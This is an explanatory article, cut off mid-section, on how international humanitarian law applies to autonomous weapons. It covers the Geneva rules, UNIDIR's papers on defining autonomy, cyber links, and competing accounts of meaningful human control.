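# Human control of autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law

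## The rules of war that bind every weapon, and what makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some, mostly defences against incoming missiles, have been in service for decades. No treaty deals specifically with them, so their use in war falls under international humanitarian law (IHL), the general law that limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. States and lawyers disagree on whether IHL already requires people to keep control over autonomous weapons, whether new rules are needed, and whether any of these rules restrict the making of military AI as well as its use.

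### When the law applies, and whom it binds

IHL has two older names, the law of war and the law of armed conflict. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) treats the terms as near equivalents, though some lawyers exclude the law of neutrality from IHL. Apart from a few peacetime duties, such as training soldiers in the rules, IHL applies only in armed conflict. It does not cover police who send an armed robot against a gunman in a city at peace. *What is International Humanitarian Law?*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that IHL covers fighting between a government and an armed group only when the violence is intense enough and the group organised enough, which excludes riots. Once a conflict exists, the same rules bind every side. The UN Charter separately governs whether a state may go to war, so a state defending itself gets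 no looser rules for its weapons than the aggressor does.

The rules come from treaties and custom. A treaty binds the states that join it. Customary law grows out of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, and it binds all parties to a conflict, including armed groups. All 196 states have ratified the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, according to the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions*, but those conventions deal mainly with people who are not fighting or have stopped, such as the wounded, the shipwrecked, prisoners and civilians. The rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which merged two previously distinct bodies of law, the "Geneva" rules on protecting people and the "Hague" rules on the means and methods of fighting. The ILA American Branch (2015), part of the International Law Association, counts this merger among the Protocol's most important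 developments.

According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the Protocol by June 2025. Some military powers have not joined. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in December 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed it.

Custom must supply many of the rules for a state in that position, as the Lieber Institute's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual* (2024) points out. The United States accepts the core principles of distinction and proportionality as part of the law of war, but treaty and custom can differ on the details. Under the Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one, and a similar presumption covers houses, schools and places of worship. These rules matter for a weapon that uses sensors to classify people or objects. In the 2015 edition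 of its manual, the Department of Defense quoted them and then denied that custom contained any such presumption. It has since revised the manual's treatment of the subject, and the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) examines the changes.

### What the rules demand

Article 35 of the Protocol begins with the principle that the parties' right to choose methods or means of warfare "is not unlimited". It forbids weapons that by their nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, a rule that protects soldiers as well as civilians. It also forbids methods that may be expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. Under Article 36, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

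Lawyers distinguish between whether a weapon is unlawful in itself and whether someone has used it lawfully. Poison and blinding lasers are unlawful no matter who uses them. A rifle is a lawful weapon, but a soldier can still commit a crime with one. Most of the argument over autonomous weapons is about whether their use is lawful. Suppose, for example, that a commander wants to destroy an enemy air-defence radar mounted on a truck and parked at the edge of a town.

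The first rule is distinction (Articles 48 and 52). The commander may direct the attack only at a military objective, never at civilians or civilian objects. For an object to be a military objective, its nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A military radar meets this test. A house that enemy troops are using also meets it, but may stop meeting it soon after they leave. People's status can also change, because civilians lose their protection from attack for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting.

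Article 51 bans indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks not aimed at a specific military objective, attacks with a weapon that cannot be aimed at one, and attacks with a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. Shelling the whole edge of the town because the truck is somewhere there would be indiscriminate.

The same article contains the rule of proportionality. Even a well-aimed attack on the radar is unlawful if the commander should expect it to cause civilian death, injury or damage that is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so the test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, not on the number of dead afterwards. The two also have no common unit. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the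 Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, argues that weighing lives against military advantage therefore requires a value judgement, not just a calculation.

Article 57 turns these rules into a list of precautions. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, for example by using a smaller warhead or attacking at night. They must not launch an attack that they should expect to be disproportionate. The ICRC explains "feasible" as possible in practice, given all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. The article also requires the attacker to call off or suspend the attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive.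 Unlike the earlier clauses, this one does not specify to whom it must become apparent.

Most of these duties apply to an "attack", which has a wider meaning in law than in everyday use. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in ...". A ship's crew that fires on an approaching bomber is carrying out an attack, just as the bomber's crew is. Moving troops is not an attack, but the general duty to take constant care to spare civilians still applies to it.

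### One strike, three weapons

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a SIPRI study of 381 military systems, lists the steps between the decision to use force and the explosion as identifying, tracking, prioritising, selecting and engaging a target. It found 154 systems with some autonomy in these steps. In 50 of them, the software only advised an operator, who decided whether to fire. Another 49 could engage a target without a person's direct involvement. For many of the rest, public sources did not make clear whether they could do so.

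Suppose first that the commander sends a remotely piloted drone. Software may keep the aircraft on course and mark vehicles in the camera picture, but a remote crew concludes that the shape on the screen is the radar, looks at what is around it, picks the moment and releases the missile. If a bus pulls up beside the truck, the crew can wait. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, calls such a weapon "human-in-the-loop" because it can deliver force only on a human command. The missile may well steer itself on its way down, but that alone does not make it an autonomous weapon in the sense used in the legal debate, because a person has already picked the target.

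The Phalanx is an American gun that defends ships at close range. When its radar detects an object, its computer checks whether the object is getting closer, whether it will hit the ship if it keeps to its predicted path, and whether its speed is within limits that the crew can adjust. In supervised mode, the gun then fires without waiting for approval, because an incoming missile may leave too little time for anyone to give it. An operator watches and can abort. This arrangement is called "human-on-the-loop", meaning that the weapon selects targets and fires under the oversight of someone who can override it.

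The commander could also send a Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area looking for a target. Before launch, people decide where it may attack and what sort of target it should look for. It flies to the area, turns on a seeker that searches for radar signals, and dives on a radar it finds, with nobody confirming the target. Weapons that select and attack targets without any human input or interaction are called "human-out-of-the-loop".

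| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Phalanx, supervised mode | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to use the weapon and setting its limits | Person | Person | Person |
| Finding and identifying a target | Person, perhaps with software's help | Machine | Machine |
| Choosing which target to hit | Person | Machine | Machine |
| Firing or diving | Person | Machine, with an operator watching | Machine |
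| Stopping the attack | Person | Person, if there is time | No one after launch |

The loop terms describe how a weapon is used more than what kind of weapon it is. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, has a mode for each of the three terms. The manufacturer built it to work on its own and added the other modes after prospective buyers worried about mistakes. According to the manufacturer, every customer in 2017 had set the gun to require a human command. Air-defence systems can also generally switch between requiring human approval to fire and firing under supervision.

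Even when people are "out of the loop", they have made some decisions beforehand. The British Dual-Mode Brimstone is a missile that can search an assigned area for armoured vehicles, and its operator has to assess before launch whether friendly forces or civilians in that area are at risk. The operator makes this judgement earlier, and about an area and a type of target instead of one vehicle in view. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues see the core problem as the user of an autonomous weapon not knowing exactly what it will strike, when or where. The Harpy's user would have had to foresee the bus. The weapon would not detect it, since the target recognition software that Boulanin and Verbruggen surveyed matched signals or shapes against a stored library and could not detect civilians around a target.

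It also becomes hard to say when the attack on the radar began. On one view, an attack starts when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues say it starts when the weapon is activated, because anything in its area of operations that fits its target profile is in direct danger from then on, even if the sensors haven't detected it. They take the idea from an older discussion of landmines. A later version of the Harpy can stay in the air for nine hours, so if the attack begins at launch, the people who plan it have to answer for everything that might change on the ground in that time. Dating the attack from detection would mean that no person is making decisions when it begins.

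### Where the disagreement starts

Governments disagree about what makes a weapon autonomous. The US definition of 2012 covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and the ICRC's definition is similar. A British doctrine of 2017 reserved the word for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". A Harpy meets the first two definitions but almost certainly not the third, so two governments could both promise never to field a weapon outside human control and be ruling out very different weapons. Lawyers now usually use the broader definition, which is more useful because it covers weapons that exist.

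The main forum for the dispute is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

The parties do agree that the law's duties fall on people and that a weapon cannot be held to account for breaking them. They do not agree on what those people must do in person. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, set out two readings. If IHL governs only effects, a military may use any mixture of people and machines as long as the expected and actual results are lawful, and a sufficiently accurate machine could take over every step in the table after the first. If IHL also requires human evaluation, some judgements must stay with a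 person however good the machine becomes. The text of the Protocol does not settle which reading is correct. Its drafters gave the duties of verifying, weighing and refraining to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but left open how much of that work a planner may hand to a machine.

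## What UNIDIR's 2017 papers said

In 2016 the member states of the CCW set up a formal working group on autonomous weapons, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), and asked it to consider a working definition of these weapons. The group first met in November 2017. Around that time the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published two papers to help the delegates, both with the main title *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*. One is a primer on the concerns people have about autonomous weapons and on the ways of defining them. The other, by Kerstin Vignard, was released on 16 November and examines how such weapons relate to cyber operations.

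The two 2017 papers are numbers 6 and 7 in a series of eight short papers published from 2014 to 2018. The first in the series, *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), says it aims to give policymakers "conceptual frameworks" rather than policy recommendations. The 2017 papers keep to that aim. Neither gives a legal opinion, recommends a treaty or claims that IHL restricts AI research. The legal duty they discuss at the development stage is the Article 36 review, which covers new weapons, means and methods of warfare, not research in general. Without taking a side, the primer reports that Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, called in 2013 for a moratorium on developing "lethal autonomous robots", and that the Dutch government opposed a moratorium on developing fully autonomous weapons.

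UNIDIR makes a few passing remarks on the law. It writes in the primer that IHL "implicitly entails a certain level of human judgment", and elsewhere that IHL does not oblige a military to watch a missile in flight. It gives no legal argument for either remark, so neither does much to settle the dispute over human control.

### The 2014 paper on human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), the second paper in the series, examines what the phrase could mean. Article 36 wanted people to have such control over each individual attack. Others were already using the phrase for control over the weapon, or over its "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. Some held that a person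 must make every decision to attack, while others thought a well-designed and reliable system provided enough control. Speaking for Article 36, Boillot (2014) said in *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014* that human control was implicit in existing law but not explicitly required.

UNIDIR lists eight matters that affect control. A user can limit where a weapon operates and for how long. Treaties already limit how long some mines can stay active. A 1907 Hague convention does this for unanchored sea mines, and a CCW protocol does it for anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance. It also matters whether the weapon behaves predictably, whether it attacks people or only objects, and whether it stays in one place or moves in search of targets. The remaining three are how well its operators know it, what rate of unlawful results would be acceptable, and how outsiders could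 verify that a state keeps to the limits. UNIDIR doubts that some of these would work in practice. A military could get round a time limit by reactivating the weapon whenever the limit expired, and nobody could check that a submarine drone out of radio contact had stopped.

The paper also considers two alternatives to meaningful human control. States could judge a weapon by how predictably it complies with IHL, which they can in theory measure before deployment. But tests may not resemble the battlefield, and the approach assumes that IHL already contains every ethical rule that matters. States could instead require that a person intended each use of lethal force, but would then have to decide whether the designer's, the programmer's or the commander's intention counts. UNIDIR calls meaningful human control "an approach" to the discussion, "not a solution", and thinks the term may not need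 a precise definition, since IHL treaties also leave "unnecessary suffering" undefined.

### Concerns and characteristics

By 2017 the concerns extended well beyond human rights and law, and the primer groups them under ten headings. Some people object to letting a machine decide to kill, while others see a duty to use autonomous weapons if they would spare civilians. Governments worry about arms races, the spread of cheap weapons to terrorists, and a "flash war" that machines escalate before anyone can intervene. Some also fear that regulation would cost them access to technology that has civilian uses. Commanders may refuse to use a system they cannot trust, or soldiers may trust it too much. UNIDIR adds that most of the talks dealt with autonomy "in motion", meaning machines that act on their surroundings, and neglected autonomy "at rest", such as software that proposes targets or estimates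 civilian harm.

UNIDIR points out a consequence of holding the talks in the CCW, where IHL dominates. If the objection to autonomous weapons is that machines cannot yet meet the legal standards, then once machines can meet them, "there is no existing legal impediment" to developing or using the weapons. UNIDIR attributes this conclusion to how states have framed the subject and does not argue for it. The conclusion holds only if IHL is read as governing effects alone.

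What someone worries about determines which features of a weapon they look at. The primer does not pair concerns with characteristics one by one, but its discussion supports these matches:

| Concern | Characteristics that matter |
|---|---|
| Machines deciding to kill | Lethality, and whether a person or the weapon chooses the target |
| Legal review of new weapons | Whether the system keeps learning after deployment |
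| Distinction | Accuracy in identifying targets |
| Commanders' trust | Predictability and reliability |
| Accidents | Opaque software, and unplanned behaviour when systems work together |
| Rapid escalation | Speed |

Delegates often used these terms loosely, so UNIDIR spends much of the paper separating them. Predictability means knowing what a system will do, and reliability means that it consistently performs well. A laptop whose battery always dies in the sun is predictable but unreliable. Precision means that shots land close together, even if they all land in the outer ring of the target. Accuracy means hitting what the shooter aimed at. UNIDIR considers speed and the ability to work without a radio link to be reasons for wanting autonomy, not characteristics of it.

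The distinction with the most direct legal effect is between adjustable and adaptive systems. The American Patriot air-defence system is adjustable, because its crew can switch it between manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes. An adaptive system changes its own behaviour as new data come in. Engineers can "freeze" a machine-learning system before deployment so that it stops learning. If they don't, the weapon in the field soon differs from the one the lawyers reviewed. However, a frozen system may encounter something absent from its training data and misclassify it with high confidence.

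UNIDIR also identifies a possible loophole. A military could link several components, none of which can select and attack a target alone, into a "system of systems" that can. A definition applied to each component separately would not cover the combined system.

### Three approaches to a definition

A technology-centred definition describes the object itself. The CCW has usually worked this way, using technical criteria such as range and payload to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. UNIDIR sees several difficulties with applying this approach to autonomous weapons. Engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, and to some of its functions but not others. A description of today's technology soon goes out of date. Hardware criteria also cannot separate defence from offence, since a laser that shoots down incoming drones could also fire at other targets. An autonomous supply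 convoy with a gun for self-defence might fall outside the definition because it was not designed primarily as a weapon.

Human-centred definitions describe what people do. They include the "loop" terms, meaningful human control and the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Diplomats without technical training can follow this approach, and it starts from people's existing legal duties. But automation changes how operators behave, often for the worse, and a human who is part of a system is hard to test.

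The task-based approach defines autonomous weapons by the functions a person has handed over to a machine. The ICRC's definition is the main example. It does not depend on any particular technology, but it covers weapons that militaries have used for decades. It could also cover separate intelligence systems that help to "select" targets without being attached to a weapon.

UNIDIR proposes using all three in order. States would first agree on the role they want people to keep, then identify the tasks where autonomy threatens that role, and only then discuss technical features.

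### One gun under six definitions

The Phalanx, the ship-defence gun described earlier, is classified differently under each approach. It is automatic under a technology-centred definition that reserves "autonomous" for machines that learn or reason, because its computer applies rules that people wrote in advance. It is autonomous under a task-based definition, because in supervised mode it selects an incoming missile and fires without approval. Under a human-centred definition, the answer depends on whether an operator with a few seconds to press a button has enough control.

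The primer examines six working definitions. Applied to a Phalanx in supervised mode, they divide evenly:

| Definition | What makes a weapon autonomous | Is the Phalanx autonomous? |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2017 | It selects and engages targets by preset criteria, and no one can stop the attack after launch | No, the operator can abort |
| France, 2016 | It has no human supervision or link to the chain of command | No, the crew supervises it |
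| United Kingdom, 2017 | It understands "higher-level intent and direction" | No |
| United States, 2012 | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention, even if an operator can override it | Yes |
| ICRC, 2016 | It selects and attacks targets without human intervention | Yes |
| Switzerland | It wholly or partly replaces a person in tasks that IHL governs | Yes |

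Even the "yes" answers depend on the word "select". UNIDIR notes that if selecting means deciding which kinds of object belong in the target library, people do it beforehand and the machine only finds matches, so hardly any weapon would be autonomous. A related weakness of the American definition is that a commander could name a whole class, such as "vehicles", as the target and call the weapon semi-autonomous because a person had selected the target. The Swiss definition has the opposite problem. Software does part of the targeting for most modern weapons, so nearly all of them might qualify as autonomous.

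UNIDIR also found conflicting accounts of the C-RAM, a version of the Phalanx that protects bases on land from rockets and mortars. It reportedly works in automatic mode, but there are also claims that a person is "in the loop" for every engagement. Such weapons had caused little controversy in over 30 years, which UNIDIR connects with their use against objects, in defence, and in places with few civilians around. None of the six definitions mentions this combination of conditions.

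UNIDIR expected the discussion of definitions to be "driven by political and strategic motivations" because the choice of definition affects states' interests. A government that owns a Phalanx may fear that a broad definition will cast doubt on a weapon it already relies on. A government that wants a ban may prefer a definition that covers as much as possible, while one that wants to avoid restrictions may prefer a definition that covers only machines that do not exist. To reduce the influence of these motivations, UNIDIR suggested that states first define autonomous weapons broadly, without implying that any are unlawful, then identify the troubling uses and decide how to address them.

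Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quoted UNIDIR's warning and found 12 official definitions. They criticised the British and French ones for describing machines that did not exist, so that a promise not to build them would constrain nothing. Their own "value-neutral" definition covers an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to reach a goal, can identify, select or attack a target without another agent's intervention, and is deployed to exert kinetic force on a person or object. The definition applies whether or not people supervise the agent, because Taddeo and Blanchard treat autonomy and control as separate properties. It avoids the problem they found in the British definition, but it is not neutral on every disputed point. Requiring kinetic force, for example, appears to exclude a cyber operation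 that only disables a computer network.

### Autonomous weapons and cyber operations

Vignard's paper starts from the fact that the UN discussed autonomy in weapons and conflict in cyberspace separately. Cyber security came first, with a Russian-sponsored resolution in 1998. From 2004 a series of expert groups met in private, with 15 to 25 states in each and no observers. Like the CCW's own group, they were called Groups of Governmental Experts, but they had no connection with the CCW. Three of the five groups produced agreed reports, which confirmed that international law applies to cyberspace. The fifth failed to reach consensus in June 2017. The CCW talks admitted campaigners and outside specialists and concentrated on IHL. Human control and weapons reviews were central to those talks but never came up in the cyber groups. Foreign ministries usually sent different officials to the two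 sets of talks.

UNIDIR had tried to connect the subjects before. For its 2014 public event, *Weapons, technology and human control*, it scheduled a talk on meaningful human control over attacks next to one on cyberweapons.

Vignard identifies five features that the two fields share:

- Both depend on complex learning algorithms.
- Private companies do most of the development.
- Malicious actors have an interest in both. They already buy and sell tools for exploiting software flaws, and might build crude autonomous weapons from commercial parts.
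- Traditional arms control fits badly, because anyone can copy software almost instantly and at almost no cost. When the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group, tried to restrict intrusion software, they hampered legitimate security research.
- Testing and verification are difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but they may be unable to tell military code from civilian code, and few states or companies would let them read it.

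Vignard's examples show how far automation had already gone in cyber operations. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which machines had to find and repair flaws in their own software within seconds, instead of the usual months, while looking for weaknesses in their opponents'. The Pentagon later hired the team behind the winning system, Mayhem, to look for flaws in military software. Vignard also reports an allegation by Edward Snowden, who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency, that the agency was developing a programme called MonsterMind that might automatically strike back at the source of an attack. Snowden warned that a mistake by such a system could start a war. Vignard also asks when an "automated" response to a cyber threat becomes an autonomous one, the same question that arises with the Phalanx.

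The paper then describes three ways cyber operations and autonomous weapons affect each other. One is that each can drive the development of the other as a countermeasure. The more a military relies on weapons run by software, the more its enemies gain from learning to hack them. They could plant an exploit for a flaw unknown to the weapon's makers and leave it dormant until they need it. Better protection then encourages better attacks. Vignard notes that the threat of jammed communications can also be an argument for more autonomy, since a weapon that needs no radio link can keep working when communications are jammed.

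Another risk is that autonomous systems interact in unintended ways. On an online marketplace, two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until a biology textbook that normally sold for under $40 cost more than $23 million. Neither program had malfunctioned. Stock markets have had "flash crashes" for similar reasons. Vignard argues that military systems could escalate in the same way into a "flash conflict", that an enemy could deliberately provoke one, and that a single military's systems could clash if they came from different suppliers. Using the same code everywhere would make the systems more compatible, but every weapon would then have the same flaws.

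Autonomous weapons are also open to cyber attack. Ordinary weapons already have this problem. In 2014 Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's director of operational testing, reviewed American systems and concluded that nearly all those tested had significant weaknesses. Autonomy can make the problem worse. A weapon that operates for a long time without communications gives an enemy more time to find a flaw, and its owners may be unable to repair or recall it. The "Heartbleed" bug existed in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before anyone discovered it. Operators also get used to learning systems behaving in surprising ways, as when the Go program AlphaGo played a move in 2016 that experts called "non-human". They may then fail to recognise strange behaviour as a sign of hacking.

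Small changes to a stop sign can make a self-driving car's software read it as a different sign, although a person would see nothing wrong. An enemy could use similar tricks to make a weapon misclassify its targets without breaking into it. Someone could also tamper with its training data, or feed false data to a decision-support system so that a human commander approves the wrong strike.

Gilmore's findings concern real weapons, but the textbook and the stop sign are analogies from civilian life, and Vignard cites no case in which anyone turned an autonomous weapon against its owner or civilians. Although she does not develop the point, the possibility still matters for IHL because the precautions require an attacker to forecast what a weapon will hit. An enemy who can change how the weapon classifies objects can make that forecast wrong after launch, when there may be nobody who can notice.

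Vignard nevertheless concludes that states should keep the two sets of talks apart. Cyber operations, unlike physical weapons, raise doubts about what "territory" and "armed attack" mean in the UN Charter. She also asks CCW delegates to remember that their decisions about human control could affect cyber operations. The ICRC's definition would not automatically exclude an autonomous cyber operation. The 2012 US directive did exclude such operations, but people familiar with its drafting told her that this was to save time, not on principle.

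### The 2018 primer on AI

The last paper in the series, UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* of 2018, explains AI to CCW delegates. It defines intelligence as the ability to determine the best course of action towards a goal, and autonomy as the freedom to pursue it. A chess grandmaster with tied hands is intelligent but has little autonomy. People decide how much freedom to give a machine, so making it more capable does not by itself make it more autonomous. The paper describes the AI of its day as "brittle", unable to transfer a skill from one task to another, and concludes that people remain responsible for knowing when and where to use it. UNIDIR warned that the paper was only a snapshot, and general-purpose models have since made its claim that every AI system is limited to a single task or domain out of date.

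In April 2018, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an expert group that has called for a ban on autonomous weapons, published a criticism of the UNIDIR paper on its website. *Unpriming the pump* (Suchman, 2018) was a signed opinion piece, not a formal ICRAC statement. Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, objected that the paper opened with rapid progress and left the limits of AI until later. The paper's leading example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go. UNIDIR had said that such methods work when the goal is clear, the environment is constrained and a computer can simulate the interactions. Suchman thought these conditions should have served as a warning about military use. She also singled out the statement that more intelligent systems "could be granted more autonomy" and would succeed in their goals, calling it a logical leap at the crux of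 the whole debate.

Much of Suchman's criticism is about emphasis, since UNIDIR did state the limits she wanted to see. Her point about goals is more fundamental, and faster progress does not resolve it, because, unlike Go, the rule of proportionality has no score that a program can learn to maximise.

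## The view that existing law already requires human control

The ICRC makes the best-developed argument that IHL already limits autonomy. The argument starts from whom the rules address and what they require those people to decide. It does not depend on machines being bad at recognising targets, so better sensors alone would not refute it.

### From duties to control

Neil Davison, an adviser in the ICRC's legal division, briefly sets out this view in a volume published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2017). He argues that although the parties to a conflict are states and armed groups, the rules on attacks address the people who plan, decide on and carry them out. In his view, those people cannot transfer their legal duties, or their accountability for breaching them, to a machine.

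The duties largely consist of judging whether a target is military, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether to call off the attack. Some weapons could leave people unable to do this. Davison gives the example of a mobile weapon that searches a wide area for a long time without supervision or a radio link. The commander who authorised its launch will not know exactly where or when it will attack, and so may be unable to make these judgements if circumstances change. Davison concludes that users must choose a weapon, and a way of using it, that preserves their ability to do so. Some human control over how the weapon functions will therefore "always be necessary", which may limit how much autonomy is lawful.

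The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: Selected Issues* (2025) explains that the judgements have to concern a particular attack because what the law protects depends on the circumstances. A civilian who steals weapons from a base loses protection if the theft is meant to help the enemy, but not if it is for personal gain. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since the United States and Canada regard it as a wish to negotiate, while France and Belgium regard it as surrender. An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a stored "target profile", such as a shape or a radar signal. The ICRC argues that assessments like these cannot be reduced to such a profile.

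The firmest part of the argument for human control relies on an explicit rule, the ban on indiscriminate attacks, and not only on what the other rules presuppose. The ban covers weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires, and people can limit only the effects they can foresee. The ICRC compares using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand or predict to "blind firing".

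In the earlier example, a commander sends a Harpy, a munition that circles in search of radar signals, against a radar truck at the edge of a town. The ICRC, too, dates an attack from activation, and counts each engagement as a separate attack. At launch, the commander must therefore be satisfied that every strike the Harpy might make would be lawful, anywhere in its search area and at any time in its flight, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. If buses use the road all day, a bus beside the truck is foreseeable. The commander could shorten the flight, shrink the search area or wait until night. If these measures are not enough, the commander must not launch the Harpy.

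The duty to take precautions may require a different weapon anyway. A drone crew could watch the truck and hold fire until the bus had gone. In the ICRC's view, a commander who chose the Harpy could not excuse not waiting by saying that the Harpy did not allow it, because the test is whether the precaution was feasible with any available weapon. The argument is weaker if the enemy's air defences would probably shoot the drone down, because feasibility also depends on military circumstances.

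### Control over effects

Davison wrote of control over the weapon's functioning. By September 2026 the ICRC was using more careful wording at the GGE. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks, the ICRC told delegates that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack", but not necessarily to have direct control over the weapon itself. The ICRC added that this was not a new rule, because existing rules already require users to be able to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do.

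The two versions are compatible, because Davison counted limits that people set before launch as a form of control, alongside supervision afterwards. But the later wording is easier to defend. Gunners do not steer an artillery shell in flight, but they control its effects through their choice of ammunition, aim and timing. At the same session, Singapore objected to wording that seemed to imply constant control, because an air-defence crew may have only seconds to act. That objection does not apply to the ICRC's formula, because a ship's crew can control the effects of a Phalanx, the automatic gun described earlier, largely by keeping civilian aircraft out of its range and setting the limits on what it will engage.

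The words "specific attack" make the formula stricter, because they mean a commander cannot rely on a weapon's average performance. A seeker that picked out the right radar in almost every desert trial may do much worse near a civilian airport, so a commander who knows only the trial results does not know what it will hit there.

iPRAW, an international panel of researchers on the regulation of autonomous weapons, gave the GGE an example of two systems that both select and engage targets without human intervention. One shoots down incoming munitions. The other does the same and also fires back at their source. Good design and continued supervision might provide enough control over the first. The counterattack would require someone to understand the situation at the place the fire came from and make a legal judgement before using force, because the enemy may have fired from beside a school.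 A rule about the degree of autonomy would treat the systems alike, while a rule about effects would not.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control", which dominates this debate, began as a proposal for new law. In *Killer Robots* (2013), a response to British government policy, the campaign group Article 36 called for a "positive obligation in international law" to keep individual attacks under such control. It had already called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. Governments soon took up the idea. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*, Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland firmly supported requiring people to control each attack.

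The slogan left open what made control meaningful. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for CCW delegates, began from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding why, is not in control in any real sense. From these they developed four elements:

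- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the place where it will operate.
- A person starts the process while that information is still relevant, and timely intervention remains possible.
- People are accountable for what happens.

Roff and Moyes present these as factors that increase control, and say that how much control is enough is a political decision. They also accept that another system may intervene when a process is too fast for people, and that "timely" intervention can mean anything from picoseconds to days.

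Horowitz and Scharre, two American security researchers, had offered a shorter account in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). In their view, operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons, with enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. The military must also have designed and tested the weapon, and trained its operators, so that they can control its use effectively. Horowitz and Scharre based their account on existing military practice, reasoning that a standard most accepted weapons would fail could not be right.

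*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts a theory of moral responsibility into two conditions for human control. The "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts where it operates. The "tracing" condition requires that its actions lead back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for it. The "system" can include people and procedures as well as the machine.

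| Definition | What it would forbid |
|---|---|
| Article 36, 2013 | Any attack that is not itself under meaningful control, however well the weapon performs overall |
| Roff and Moyes, 2016 | At the extreme, force without any human control, and approval of a computer's prompts without understanding them |
| Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 | Attacks by people who know too little to judge their lawfulness, and the use of untested weapons or untrained operators |
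| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018 | Systems that cannot respond to morally relevant facts, or whose actions lead back to nobody who understood them |

A Harpy at the edge of the town would probably fail the tracking condition, because a bus full of passengers is a decisive reason not to strike and nothing in the system can respond to it after launch. The same munition could meet the condition over a stretch of sea that the navy has cleared of civilian ships, because people have already dealt with the reasons against striking that it cannot detect. Horowitz and Scharre's test gives similar results, but it depends on what the commander knows about the area before launch. The tracking condition also applies to weapons with no autonomy. A soldier at the controls of a remotely operated gun may fail it if the screen does not show the facts that matter.

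Horowitz and Scharre's second requirement is nearly the same as the ICRC's control over effects, and IHL supports it well. The other accounts include elements that are harder to find in the law. An attacker can obey the law and still ignore a moral reason, such as the value of showing mercy to an enemy who may lawfully be killed. Accountability matters to lawyers, but an attacker who took every precaution has not broken Article 57 merely because investigators later cannot establish who did what.

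Horowitz and Scharre also wrote that some people saw meaningful human control as a guide for designing and using weapons so that people can comply with the existing law of war. Others thought the existing rules were insufficient and wanted to add control as a principle alongside distinction and proportionality. The ICRC's derivation of human control from existing law fits the first view, while its treaty proposals come closer to the second.

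### Three kinds of control measure

The derivation and the definitions do not specify what a commander should do. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues tried to specify this in their 2020 report for SIPRI and the ICRC. Under their two general conditions, the user must have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in the specific environment, and must exercise judgement and intent in the use of force. They sorted the practical means of meeting these conditions into three groups.

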